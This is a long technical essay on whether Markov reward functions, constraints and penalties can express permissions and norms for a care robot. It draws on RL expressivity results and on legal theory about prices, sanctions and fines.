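If the designer has already decided what the robot should do in every state, a reward of 0 for the chosen action and −1 for every other action makes that policy optimal, and no other policy does as well from every state. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that such a reward exists for any stationary deterministic policy, meaning one that picks a single action based only on the current state. They say that if representing a task only meant making the right policy optimal, the problem would be "rather trivial".

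A reward function can always make the short cut optimal for the robot when the resident consents to it, and the corridor optimal when she refuses. But it does not represent the fact that the corridor is also permitted when she consents.

### A set of acceptable policies

Permissions usually leave several policies open, so a better test is whether a reward can make all the acceptable policies optimal and no others. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward can do this if and only if there is a list of one or more actions $o(s)$ for each state *s* such that the acceptable policies are exactly those that choose only from $o(s)$ in every state. These include policies that choose at random from the list.

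One direction of the proof uses a reward of 0 for actions on the list and −1 for the rest. The other direction defines $o(s)$ as the actions that attain the highest value in *s*, which works because all optimal policies share the same best achievable values.

The bedroom rule passes this test as long as the state records consent and emergencies and the robot always has at least one permitted action. The rule then specifies which actions are permitted in each state.

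A reward function cannot express some other norms because they link choices made in different states. Suppose the home has an east and a west corridor, and the robot may use either but must go out and return by the same one, leaving the other free for wheelchairs. The state records the robot's position and direction but not which corridor it used on the way out. Two policies are acceptable: east both ways and west both ways. If both are optimal, then either corridor is optimal on the way out, and either is optimal on the way back. Going out by the east corridor and returning by the west is therefore also optimal, although the rule forbids it.

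This example has the same structure as one in Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Their example has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. Another of their examples is the instruction to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. Skalse and Abate add that no Markov reward makes a random policy the only optimal one. If fairness required the robot to toss a coin between two residents with equal claims, a reward that made tossing the coin optimal would also make it optimal to always favour one of them.

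Abel and colleagues also give a different kind of counterexample, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. For example, two policies for a robot that works on the ground floor might differ only in how they would treat the bedrooms upstairs. Both have the same return from the robot's starting point, so no reward function can rank one above the other from there. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that policies with the same results are equally good. But the difference can matter for permissions if the household later moves the robot upstairs.

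To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, there were some sets that no reward could express. The share of sets that rewards could express fell as the policies within a set differed more. The researchers also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

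Random sets are a harsh test because real norms are not random. Many norms, like the bedroom rule, apply to a single act in given circumstances. If the state includes those circumstances, each such norm corresponds to a list of actions.

### A derivation: why the task reward breaks the encoding

Skalse and Abate do not discuss permission, but their proposition implies that a reward function can make the care robot's optimal actions exactly the permitted ones in every state. One such function gives the robot 0 for every permitted action and −1 for every forbidden one. Without consent or an emergency, the corridor earns 0 and the short cut −1, so only the corridor is optimal. With consent, both earn 0, so both are optimal.

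The encoding is exact only because all the permitted actions tie. A robot trained on this reward has no reason to choose the faster route, or to deliver the medicine at all if it is permitted to stand still. The designer therefore has to add the value of the delivery. With a penalty of 3 for an unpermitted entry, the totals are:

| Situation | Corridor | Short cut | Optimal | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
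| No consent or emergency | 8 | 7 | Corridor | Corridor |
| Consent | 8 | 10 | Short cut | Both |

The robot still behaves correctly, but an action that is not optimal may now be either permitted or forbidden. Counting every action within a fixed margin of the best option as permitted does not help, because the permitted corridor falls 2 points short when the resident consents, while the forbidden short cut falls only 1 point short when she does not.

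A larger penalty can restore the separation in this table. With a penalty of 5, the forbidden short cut is worth 5, which is 3 points less than the best action, so a cut-off of 2.5 would separate the permitted actions from the forbidden one. Abel and colleagues study this looser standard, which lets acceptable policies differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable policy. They prove that rewards can express some sets of acceptable policies under this standard that they cannot express when all acceptable policies must tie.

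But the penalty then has to grow with the amount of work. Consider a shift of ten deliveries in which nine residents consent and one refuses. A policy of always taking the corridor breaches nothing and earns 80, while always taking the short cut breaches the rule once and earns 100 minus the penalty. The penalty must exceed 20 for the compliant policy to score higher, or 200 in a shift of a hundred deliveries with one refusal. Even with a large enough penalty, the designer also needs the right cut-off to recover the permitted set from the reward. A separate norm reward avoids the problem because it excludes the value of the deliveries.

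### A ranking of all policies

Skalse and Abate prefer a stricter test, which requires a reward to rank every policy correctly. They argue that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex setting such as robotics, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. They prove that a goal built from several rewards can be expressed as a single Markov reward only if some weighted sum of those rewards produces the same ranking.

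A lexicographic order fails this test except in trivial cases. Suppose residents consent to half of the care robot's short cuts. A cautious policy always takes the corridor, so each delivery is worth 8 and it never breaches the rule. A bolder policy takes the short cut whenever the resident consents, and otherwise enters uninvited with probability *p*. Its deliveries are worth 9 + *p* on average, with *p*/2 breaches each. The lexicographic order puts the cautious policy first whenever *p* is above zero. A reward with a penalty of λ per breach does so only if

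$$8 > 9 + p - \frac{\lambda p}{2}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \lambda > 2 + \frac{2}{p}$$

The penalty must exceed 202 if *p* is 1 in 100, and 20,002 if *p* is 1 in 10,000. Since *p* can be arbitrarily small, no finite penalty is enough for every policy.

This argument depends on random policies. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest non-zero gap between their expected breaches, and a large enough penalty ranks them all lexicographically. The penalties that Neufeld and colleagues calculated for their merchant only had to make one target policy the best, which is easier than ranking every policy. Shakerinava and colleagues also concede that a simpler, single reward may be enough for a specific task in a known and fixed environment. The impossibility matters more when the designer does not know the environment, or when the agent acts partly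 at random, as learning agents do while they explore.

A single reward function also generally cannot express a threshold, for a different reason. If the limit is 0.1 unpermitted entries per shift, reducing the average from 0.3 to 0.2 brings the robot closer to compliance, but reducing it from 0.1 to 0 does not, because the robot already complies. A weighted sum improves by the same amount in both cases. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward function can express this kind of goal only in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the limit.

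A Markov reward can also fail to express norms about repetition. A nursing home might think that ten intrusions on the same resident are more than ten times as bad as one. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice, a designer who starts with a reward that counts intrusions can't find another Markov reward whose total falls with the square of that count. This is because two rewards that rank all histories alike have totals that differ only by rescaling and shifting.

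### What constraints add

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, asks which sets of acceptable policies a list of constraints can pick out, ignoring what the agent maximises. For deterministic policies, constraints can pick out nearly every set. The only condition is that no acceptable policy takes the same actions in the same states exactly as often, after discounting, as an unacceptable one. A robot that never goes upstairs fails this condition if an acceptable and an unacceptable policy differ only in what it would do there.

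Constraints can express the corridor rule, but a single reward cannot. Suppose the robot goes back and forth indefinitely, earning a reward of 1 each time it goes out by the east corridor and 1 each time it comes back by the west, with a discount factor of 0.9. Using the east corridor both ways earns a total of about 5.3, and using the west both ways earns about 4.7. Going out east and back west earns 10, and going out west and back east earns 0. Requiring a total of at least 2 and at most 8 therefore allows exactly the two acceptable policies. The figures come from Miura's abstract example, applied here to corridors.

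A single threshold could not do this. Miura proves that one reward and one lower threshold are enough if and only if no mixture of acceptable policies has the same average behaviour as a mixture of unacceptable ones. The bedroom rule meets this condition because, under the 0 and −1 reward, compliance totals 0 and any breach totals less.

However, the corridor result is weaker if the robot can act randomly. A robot that tosses a coin before each leg of each trip earns 5 on average, so it satisfies both limits even though it returns by the wrong corridor half the time. Adding more limits on averages would not rule it out, because it uses each corridor in each direction about as often, on average, as a robot that picks one corridor at random at the start and keeps to it. Any such limits that allow both acceptable policies must also allow a random choice between them. The coin-tossing robot can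 therefore be ruled out only by excluding one of the acceptable policies or by forbidding the robot to randomise.

The number of constraints may also be a problem. Miura's proof uses up to one for each unacceptable policy, though fewer may be enough. With two actions in each of 20 states, there are over a million deterministic policies. Constraints can express more than a single reward function can, as Abel and Ho also note in their comparison of goal languages, but the proof does not give the designer a short list of rules to write down.

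### Always being able to leave

A resident might let the robot into her room on the condition that it can leave whenever she asks. The robot could break this condition even if she never asks, by getting into a corner it cannot get out of. Skalse and Abate call tasks with this kind of condition "modal", because they concern what is possible and not only what happens. Their main example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state.

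In a known building, a designer can work out which positions have no exit and penalise the robot for entering them. Skalse and Abate prove that in any one environment, every modal task has an equivalent ordinary reward, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the task does not really depend on what is possible. If someone rearranges the furniture or fits a door that locks itself, the old penalties may miss a new trap and keep the robot out of places that are now safe. Abel and colleagues found a similar limit for sets of acceptable policies. Sometimes each of several environments has a suitable reward, but no single reward suits them all.

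A designer could reply that nursing homes are known environments and that the state can record which doors are locked. This is reasonable for a few doors, but ten doors can be locked or unlocked in 1,024 combinations, and someone would have to work out the exits for each. Skalse and Abate object that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let an agent pursue a task in surroundings the designer has not mapped.

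In one proposed alternative, the robot learns its task while also estimating from each state how well it could reach the exit if it tried. The task reward is then multiplied by a factor that falls to zero where the exit is out of reach. The proposal was not built or tested. To handle permissions, the exit estimate would also have to count only permitted routes, because a robot whose only way out is through a forbidden bedroom is able to leave but not permitted to.

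### Larger states and rewards with memory

Defenders of a single reward can often answer a counterexample by changing the state. If the state records which corridor the robot took on the way out, the permitted list for the way back can contain only that corridor, and the 0 and −1 reward works again. Bowling and colleagues trace the original failure to temporal γ-indifference and note that a later paper by Abel and colleagues resolves it by enlarging the state. The automata in Neufeld's restraining bolts also enlarge the state.

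Alternatively, the reward itself can depend on the past. Bowling and colleagues point out that the first four axioms are enough for this. If *h* is the history so far and *t* the next step, the reward can be the change in value that the step makes:

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

The drawback is that the agent, or whoever supplies the reward, may have to remember everything that has happened, though sometimes a little memory is enough. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) argues that agents with several objectives, or several people to serve, probably need either rewards that depend on history or an equivalent enlargement of the state. The enlargement it proposes adds only one parameter per objective.

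A reward function cannot express some rules even when the robot has memory. An absolute ban on unpermitted entries violates continuity however much the robot remembers. A reward function also cannot express a limit on the average number of entries, because the record of one shift does not show how often the robot enters bedrooms in other shifts.

A reward function with memory can enforce a limit on what happens within a single shift, but awkwardly. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley explain on the Alignment Forum that, with a single reward, something outside the agent has to keep a running total for each objective, and the agent receives nothing until the end, when it is clear whether the total has met the threshold. The care robot would work a whole shift before getting one reward for all its deliveries. They prefer to give the agent separate rewards and a rule for combining them. When people change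 their minds about the trade-off, an agent trained on a single combined reward must learn a new policy, whereas one that has learned each objective separately can adapt faster.

A lexicographic order stays closest to ordinary reinforcement learning among the ways to use more than one number. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions and suitable discounting, some deterministic policy is still best from every starting state. In a constrained MDP, the best policy may depend on where the agent starts. A lexicographic order therefore has an advantage for a rule that the robot must follow wherever its shift begins, although the researchers add that lexicographic optimisation remains difficult in practice.

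*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective and concludes that none can express everything the others can and is also straightforward to optimise with current techniques. For instance, linear temporal logic and reward machines, which are automata that issue rewards, can each express tasks that the other cannot. A designer therefore has to choose a formalism that suits the norm. For the bedroom rule, it is enough that the state records consent and emergencies and that the norm's reward is kept separate from the task's, whereas a rule about always being able to leave requires some model of what the robot could do next.

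## When a penalty works as a price

The penalty of 3 kept the care robot out of the bedroom only because the robot had a good alternative. When the corridor is open, entering without consent is worth 10 minus the penalty and using the corridor is worth 8, so entering scores higher if the penalty is below 2. If a linen trolley blocks the corridor, the robot can wait for someone to move it, which is worth 1 because the medicine will be late, though not dangerously late. Entering then scores higher if the penalty is below 9.

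| Situation, without consent or an emergency | Best permitted option | Entry with a penalty of 5 | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor open | 8 | 5 | Takes the corridor |
| Corridor blocked | 1 | 5 | Enters the bedroom |

A penalty of 5 keeps the robot out on ordinary days, but on the day of the trolley the robot accepts the penalty and enters, although the rule is the same. Its poor alternative that day does not justify entering. The rule already has an exception for emergencies, and whoever wrote it decided that ordinary lateness was not a good enough reason. The robot overrides that decision using numbers that were only meant to measure deliveries.

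If each forbidden action involves one breach, a penalty λ deters the robot in state *s* only if

$$\lambda > \max_{a \notin P(s)} Q_0(s,a) - \max_{a \in P(s)} Q_0(s,a)$$

where $P(s)$ is the permitted set and $Q_0$ is the value of an action for the task alone. The right-hand side is the robot's temptation. It goes up with a faster motor or a blocked corridor, and neither makes an intrusion any worse for the resident.

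### Making the penalty large enough

The obvious reply is to set the penalty above the largest temptation the robot will ever face. In a finite, known problem with at least one compliant policy, such a penalty always exists. Let the best compliant policy be worth $V_c$ on the task, and let no policy be worth more than $V_{\max}$. Among the deterministic policies that break the rule, let *d* be the smallest expected number of breaches. Any penalty above

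$$\frac{V_{\max} - V_c}{d}$$

makes the compliant policy better than all of them. On the day of the trolley this is (10 − 1)/1 = 9. With a penalty of 10 the robot behaves just as it would under an absolute ban, and a defender can fairly say that a price nobody ever pays is not much of a price.

This works if the designer knows the worst case in advance. A designer who has never seen the corridor blocked might settle on 5. Choosing a huge penalty, say 1,000, guards against unforeseen cases but makes the robot too cautious on ordinary days. Suppose the corridor floor is uneven, and on one trip in a hundred the robot accidentally rolls over the bedroom threshold. A penalty of 5 lowers the corridor's expected value from 8 to 7.95, but a penalty of 1,000 lowers it to −2. The robot would then wait, which is worth 1, rather than make a delivery by the permitted route.

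Learning also gets slower. Each trip along that corridor now returns either 8 or −992, and the standard deviation of the return is about 99.5, compared with 0.5 under the smaller penalty. The robot would need about 9,900 trips to estimate the average with a standard error of one point. After a few dozen trips, it will probably have had no accident and will overrate the corridor. If it has had one, it will avoid the corridor. This may partly explain why the drone in tests by Mestres and colleagues trained badly when they raised its penalties, though they did not isolate the cause.

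### Scores that grade a breach

A designer can soften the problem by grading breaches by severity, as rulebooks do. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, give each norm *i* a score $\phi_i$, which is zero or more if the agent satisfies the norm and falls further below zero the worse the breach. They then add up only the shortfalls, weighted by the importance $\alpha_i$ of each norm:

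$$\Psi = \sum_i \alpha_i \max(0, -\phi_i)$$

The agent plans to maximise its expected total of $R - \beta\Psi$, where *R* is the task reward and β is the "conscience strength". β is therefore an exchange rate between rule-breaking and reward. Batzorig and colleagues prove that raising β never increases an optimal agent's expected violations. In their illustration, values below 0.8 left the agent under-regulated and values above 2 made it over-conservative. They see the practical design problem as choosing a value in between.

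In their trial with four simulated agents in a shared workspace, the agents came too close to one another in 18.7% of time steps without regulation and completed 96.4% of their tasks. With the full set of penalties, near-collisions fell to 2.4% of time steps and task completion fell to 91.5%. That is a good trade-off if occasional near-collisions are tolerable, but those that remain are still breaches.

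The same paper proposes a filter that corrects another controller's actions. It chooses the action *u* that minimises $(u - u_{\text{base}})^2 + \eta\Psi$, where $u_{\text{base}}$ is the original action and η sets the strength of the correction. Batzorig and colleagues say that the filter departs from the original action only as far as acceptability requires, but it may not depart that far, because it trades off violating the norm against changing the original action. Suppose a robot plans to drive 3 km/h above a speed limit, the norm has a weight of 1, and η is 2. If *u* is the robot's speed above the limit, the filter minimises $(u-3)^2 + 2u$, which gives *u* = 2, so the robot still speeds by 2 km/h. The filter brings the robot down to the limit only when η is at least 6.

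Speeding comes in degrees, so a graded score suits it. A graded score for bedrooms could also record that a robot ten centimetres inside the door has intruded less than one beside the bed. Neither robot has permission to be there, and Ψ preserves that fact because it is zero exactly when the agent satisfies every norm. But once the value of the delivery is added, the total no longer reliably shows whether the robot had permission, as with the 0 and −1 reward.

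### The price inside a constraint

Many methods for solving a constrained MDP still put a price on violations. They multiply the norm reward $r_1$ by a multiplier λ and add it to the task reward $r_0$:

$$r = r_0 + \lambda r_1$$

The multiplier is a penalty that the algorithm raises during training while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers otherwise. Economists call its correct value a shadow price because it measures how much reward the agent would gain if the limit were slightly looser. If the care robot may make 0.1 unpermitted entries per shift on average, the correct multiplier is 2 when the corridor is open and 9 when the trolley blocks it all day, the same thresholds as before.

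Training a robot on the combined reward with a fixed multiplier can fail, even if the designer chooses the multiplier well. Csaba Szepesvári shows why in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, using an example with two states, left and right. An agent on the left can stay, which earns nothing under either reward, or cross to the right, which earns 1 under the task reward and −1 under the norm reward. An agent on the right can only stay there, which earns 1 under both. Future rewards don't count, and the expected norm reward must be at least 0.

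Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8 and crosses from there with probability *q*. The expected task reward is 0.2 + 0.8*q*, and the expected norm reward is 0.2 − 0.8*q*. The limit therefore allows any *q* up to 0.25, and the best policy uses *q* = 0.25.

| Probability of crossing | Task reward | Norm reward | Combined reward with a multiplier of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
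| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

The right multiplier is 1, but the last column shows that crossing then earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as staying. Every policy therefore has the same combined reward, including one that always crosses and breaks the limit. A multiplier slightly below 1 makes the agent always cross, and one slightly above 1 makes it never cross, so no fixed multiplier singles out the policy that the constraint selects.

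Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy has the same chance of winning against an opponent who plays at random, but a player who always chooses rock soon loses to an opponent who can adapt. Similarly, a penalty can exactly replace a constraint only if it can adapt to the policy, rising without limit against any policy that breaks the constraint.

The agent in the example can cross without breaking the limit because it gets positive norm reward when it happens to start on the right. It starts there 20% of the time, which gives it 0.2 on average, and its crossings use up all of that. In a nursing home, this would be like giving the robot a point for every door it knocks on and letting those points offset intrusions on somebody who refused. The designer can prevent this by using a norm reward that is never positive and a limit of zero. Any fixed multiplier above the largest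 temptation then works, so the solution is again a large penalty.

Adjusting the multiplier during training can also make the policy unstable. According to Szepesvári, nearly all the papers that adjust the policy and the multiplier at different speeds change the multiplier more slowly. In his simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, this made the policy swing between always taking one action and always taking the other. Changing the multiplier faster than the policy stopped the swings, though the policy still approached the solution slowly. A care robot trained with the slower multiplier might alternate between entering every bedroom and entering none. Its average behavior over training could look acceptable even though the deployed version's behavior would not.

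### Prices and sanctions

Lawyers and economists distinguish prices from sanctions. *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) defines a price as money that someone must pay to do what is permitted, and a sanction as a detriment imposed for doing what is forbidden. People react to them differently. When a per-mile toll goes up, drivers drive a little less. When there is a heavy fine for speeding, they stay just below the limit. They hardly change speed if the fine doubles, but slow down at once if the limit drops.

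This gives a rough behavioural test for the robot's penalty. If raising the penalty from 5 to 6 doesn't change the robot's conduct on any kind of day, the penalty is acting as a sanction. If the robot enters less often at 6 than at 5, the penalty of 5 was acting as a price for some of its entries.

Cooter also advised lawmakers to use prices when they can measure an activity's harm but don't know how much of the activity people should engage in. He recommended sanctions when lawmakers know which conduct is unacceptable but can't measure its harm, as with the bedroom rule. The nursing home knows that entering without consent or an emergency is unacceptable, but nobody there could say whether the harm amounts to 5 points or 50.

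Cooter and Siegel (2012), in *Not the Power to Destroy*, turned the distinction into a test for American constitutional law. Congress has broader power to tax than to penalise, so courts must tell the two apart. A pure penalty condemns the conduct, exceeds what people usually gain from the conduct, and rises for intentional or repeated offences. A pure tax permits the conduct, is less than the usual gain, and stays the same however often someone pays it. In mixed cases, they classify a payment by its expected effect. It is a penalty if it would prevent nearly all the conduct, and a tax if it would only reduce the conduct and raise revenue.

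Their main case was the payment that the Affordable Care Act required from people without health insurance. Congress called it a penalty, but it was low enough for many people to pay, and it didn't rise for those who went uninsured again. The Supreme Court upheld it as a tax in 2012.

By the same standards, the robot's penalty of 5 is a mixed case. It exceeds the usual gain of 2, as a pure penalty should, but it does not rise with repetition, and subtracting a number from a total expresses no condemnation. Under the test of effects, it would be a penalty if trolleys rarely block the corridor and a tax if they block it at every mealtime. A court can rely on general effects because it is deciding what Congress has the power to do. But the resident wants to know whether the robot may come through her door today, and how often trolleys block the corridor does not answer that question.

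A designer could borrow the rising scale and set the penalty at 5 for the first unpermitted entry in a shift, 10 for the second and 15 for the third. The robot's state would have to include a count of entries, much as the automata in restraining bolts record earlier events. If the trolley stayed put all day, the robot would enter once, because 9 exceeds 5, and wait from then on, because 9 is less than 10. This limits the number of intrusions, but the penalty for the first one still works as a price.

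### Who sets the price

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, asked how the law protects an entitlement once it has decided who has it. They distinguished three ways:

- Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must get the holder's agreement, at a price the holder accepts.
- Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it by paying a value that a court or other public body sets.
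- Under an inalienability rule, the holder cannot sell it even to a willing buyer.

Except in emergencies, the bedroom rule works like a property rule. The resident can refuse entry for any reason, however much time the short cut would save. A finite penalty turns this into something like a liability rule, and not a very fair one. The designer sets the value of the resident's privacy without asking her, and she receives nothing when the robot incurs the penalty.

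Calabresi and Melamed thought a robber's penalty should exceed the value of what he took, even if every robber were caught and the penalty didn't have to make up for those who escape. The exchange might seem efficient if the robber wanted the thing more than its owner did, but his willingness to pay an official valuation doesn't show that he did, because the valuation only approximates what the thing was worth to the owner. Criminal law therefore adds what they call an "undefinable kicker", which deters people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever it suits them.

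The designer who raises the penalty from 5 to 50 is also adding a kicker. The kicker is there to protect the rule, so its size is a poor measure of how bad an intrusion is. This fits Neufeld and colleagues' finding that their merchant's less important norm needed the larger penalty.

But the law does use liability rules for car accidents, because a driver cannot bargain in advance with everyone he might hit. A thief could have made an offer, since he knows what he is about to take and from whom. The robot at the bedroom door is like the thief, since it knows whose room it is and can knock. When it rolls over the threshold on an uneven floor, it is more like the driver. So there is legal precedent for treating deliberate and accidental entries differently.

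Economists have also disputed whether social welfare should include a wrongdoer's gain. Gary Becker included it when he calculated the best level of punishment, and George Stigler objected in 1970. The care robot's reward follows Becker's approach, because the delivery earns its full 10 points even if the robot intruded to make it.

A designer who agrees with Stigler can cancel the reward for any delivery made through an unpermitted entry, much as Neufeld and colleagues suggested withholding the rewards of violations. Entering is then worth 0 and waiting is worth 1, so waiting is better even without a penalty. A faster motor doesn't change this, because any extra reward it brings for that delivery is cancelled too. But an intrusion can also increase later rewards. If the short cut saves enough battery to make the next delivery worth 3 points more, entering is worth 3 and is again better than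 waiting. The designer would have to find and cancel every such benefit.

### The bad man and the puzzled man

A sceptic could say that prices and prohibitions differ only in name. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes came close to saying this about human law in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He advised anyone who wanted to know the law and nothing else to look at it as a "bad man" would, someone who cares only about what the courts will do to him. Such a man sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount. Holmes held that a legal duty was nothing but a prediction that a person who does or omits certain things will suffer for it in court. The duty to keep a contract, for instance, meant that you must pay damages if you don't keep it.

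He supported this with the law on taking property. Some statutes let a company or public body take land if it pays fair value. Someone who wrongfully takes goods and can't return them must also pay fair value. He asked why it matters that the law calls one taking right and the other wrong if both takers pay the same.

Holmes found only two further differences and thought neither important. One was that a contract to do a prohibited act is unlawful. The equivalent matters quite a lot for the robot. If an uninvited entry only reduced the robot's reward by 5 points, a nurse in a hurry could properly order one and accept the loss, but if the entry is forbidden, she has no authority to order it.

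H. L. A. Hart replied to this view in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A fine and a tax may take the same sum, but only the fine implies that the person has broken a rule meant to guide conduct. Hart admitted that the distinction blurs in practice. Governments tax some activities to discourage them, and inflation can shrink a fine until people willingly pay it as though it were a tax. Still, an account of rules that contains only predictions of punishment leaves out how people use rules as standards for deciding what to do and for criticising one another.

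In contrast to Holmes's bad man, Hart described a "puzzled man" who wants to know what the law requires so that he can do it. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer thought this would be an odd choice if most people turned out to be more like the bad man. *Hart and the Concepts of Law* (2006) replies that Hart was asking how to decide what the law permits or requires, and that the answer doesn't depend on how many people resemble the bad man.

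The sceptic has a stronger case about robots than about people. Holmes's account of a duty, as a prediction of what someone will suffer for breaching it, fairly describes what a Q-learning agent stores about a penalised rule. We know without a survey that such a robot is a bad man, because its designer built it to respond to reward. But a nurse who asks whether the robot may go in, or a manager who reads its log, is like the puzzled man. They want to know what is permitted, and a low stored value does not tell them that.

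Holmes may not have meant to go as far as the sceptic does. He also called the law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life", and offered the bad man as a way of studying the law. Luban (1997) argues in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer* that a taste for radical rhetoric led Holmes to overstate his conclusions.

### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known evidence that people can treat a fine as a price comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. During the first four weeks they only counted the parents who collected their children late. In the fifth week, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late, while the other four introduced no fine.

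Lateness at the six centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice its earlier level, while the four without a fine had no such change. When the six centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, lateness stayed high.

The usual interpretation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them think of the extra time as a service they were buying. *What Money Can't (shouldn't) Buy* (2018), a blog post that retells arguments by the philosopher Michael Sandel, distinguishes a fine, which expresses disapproval, from a fee, which is a price and carries no moral judgement. Its example is a contractor who parks in a space for disabled people and treats the fine as a business cost. Most of us would think he had done wrong even after he paid.

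Gneezy and Rustichini also offered a different explanation. Before the fine, parents did not know what would happen if they were often late, and might have feared something serious. They learned from the fine that the worst was 10 shekels. That would account for the lasting effect, since parents still knew this after the fine ended.

Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner objected in *Freakonomics* (2005) that the fine was too small. A parent who was late every day would have paid about $60 a month in fines, on top of a monthly bill of about $380. A much larger fine might well have reduced lateness, and the experiment gives no evidence against this. Six centres in one city are also a narrow basis for a general law about fines.

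The Haifa experiment cannot show that a penalty would make a robot intrude more often. The parents already had a reason to be punctual, and the fine seems to have weakened it. The care robot has no reluctance to enter bedrooms until the designer adds a penalty, so the penalty has nothing to weaken. Batzorig and colleagues prove that, for optimal agents, a stronger penalty never increases expected violations, which rules out the Haifa result. If the designer removed the penalty and retrained the robot, it would return to its earlier behavior.

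The experiment is relevant to robots because of the people who run them. A manager who sees "uninvited entry: 5 points" next to "battery wear: 2 points" in a weekly report may come to think of intrusions as an operating cost that the system has already dealt with. The Haifa parents may have gone through a similar change in attitude, but nobody seems to have tested this with robots.

### Rules that ought to be prices

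Pricing isn't always a mistake, and much of the law uses it on purpose. A government that needs land for a road can take it and pay the owner, and a factory may have to compensate its neighbours for smoke without having to shut down. Calabresi and Melamed justify the factory rule by arguing that bargaining with many neighbours is difficult. One neighbour could demand an exorbitant sum for consenting to the smoke, and if the neighbours instead had to pay the factory to stop, some could refuse to contribute and still enjoy the cleaner air.

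A care robot also does things that affect many people slightly. Its motor is noisy at night, and it can't wake forty residents to ask whether they mind. A total ban on noise would stop all deliveries until morning. A penalty that rises with loudness and the number of sleepers nearby would make the robot drive slowly past bedrooms and do its louder manoeuvres in the kitchen, which is probably what the residents would want. It is easier here to measure the harm than to work out the right amount of noise, so Cooter's advice would be to use a price.

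Batzorig and colleagues add, in favour of prices, that people can audit an explicit β and operators can change it without retraining the underlying policy. An inspector learns more from a penalty if she also knows what the short cut is worth. For example, if the short cut is worth 10 and the penalty is 5, the robot will enter uninvited whenever its best permitted option is worth less than 5, which a manager can understand and object to.

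People who write absolute rules also make trade-offs, but they seldom write them down. Whoever limited the exception to emergencies accepted that some residents would get their medicine late while the robot waited behind a trolley. If the designer had to put a number on how bad those delays were, the home might realize that it wanted a wider exception. It could then write that exception into the rule, where residents can read it, and still forbid the robot to break the rest of the rule for a higher reward.

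## Uncertain permissions and conflicting norms

A care robot seldom knows for certain that it may enter a bedroom. The resident may have nodded at the robot or at a visitor behind it, and her consent this morning may not cover this afternoon. Suppose there is no emergency and the robot's evidence gives a probability *q* that consent is missing. With a penalty of 100 for an unpermitted entry, the short cut through the bedroom is worth 10 − 100*q* on average and the corridor is worth 8, so the robot enters when *q* is below 0.02. If the bedroom rule has strict priority, the robot never enters when there is any chance that consent is missing and another route avoids that risk.

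The robot can also be unsure what the rule requires. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* gives the example of someone who, while on a strong painkiller, agreed by text message to help a friend paint her house. He knows exactly what he wrote, but not whether it was a binding promise. Similarly, if a sedated resident waves the robot in, the robot may recognize the gesture but not know whether it counts as valid permission to enter.

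Under uncertainty, "permitted" has two meanings. Tarsney distinguishes what an agent ought to do given the facts (the "objective" sense) from what it ought to do given its beliefs (the "subjective" sense). If the robot enters when *q* is 0.5% and the resident turns out not to have agreed, it may have acted properly on its evidence, but it still breached the rule. An accurate log would record both the breach and whether the robot acted properly on its evidence.

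### What a penalty does with doubt

A penalty handles every level of doubt about whether an act breaks a rule, with no additional mechanism. If an act that is certain to break the rule has weight *W* counted against it, an act with probability *p* of breaking it has weight *p* × *W* counted against it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, recommends the same calculation for practical reasons in general.

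However, the risk the robot will accept depends on how much it could gain. On the day a linen trolley blocks the corridor, its best alternative is to wait, which is worth only 1.

| Penalty | Corridor open: enters if *q* is below | Corridor blocked: enters if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 90% |
| 100 | 2% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% |

A penalty set just above the largest temptation works like a ban when the facts are certain, but it can give very little protection when they are not. In the first row, a penalty of 10 keeps the robot out of every room it knows to be off limits, even on the day of the trolley. But on that day the robot will cross a bedroom when it is 89% sure that the resident has not agreed.

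### The car that stays in the garage

Strict priority has the opposite fault, because it can make an agent ignore its task and all its lower-priority norms. Neufeld and colleagues dropped it for this reason in their 2026 work on Pac-Man. Their example is a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so the car stays in the garage whatever its passenger wants. A care robot would stay in its charging dock for the same reason, even if a lower-priority norm required it to deliver medicine on time.

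Their remedy is approximate priority. They score each trained policy by

$$\zeta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[G]}{r_{\max}} + \sum_i b^{\,w(i)}\, \mathbb{E}[f_i]$$

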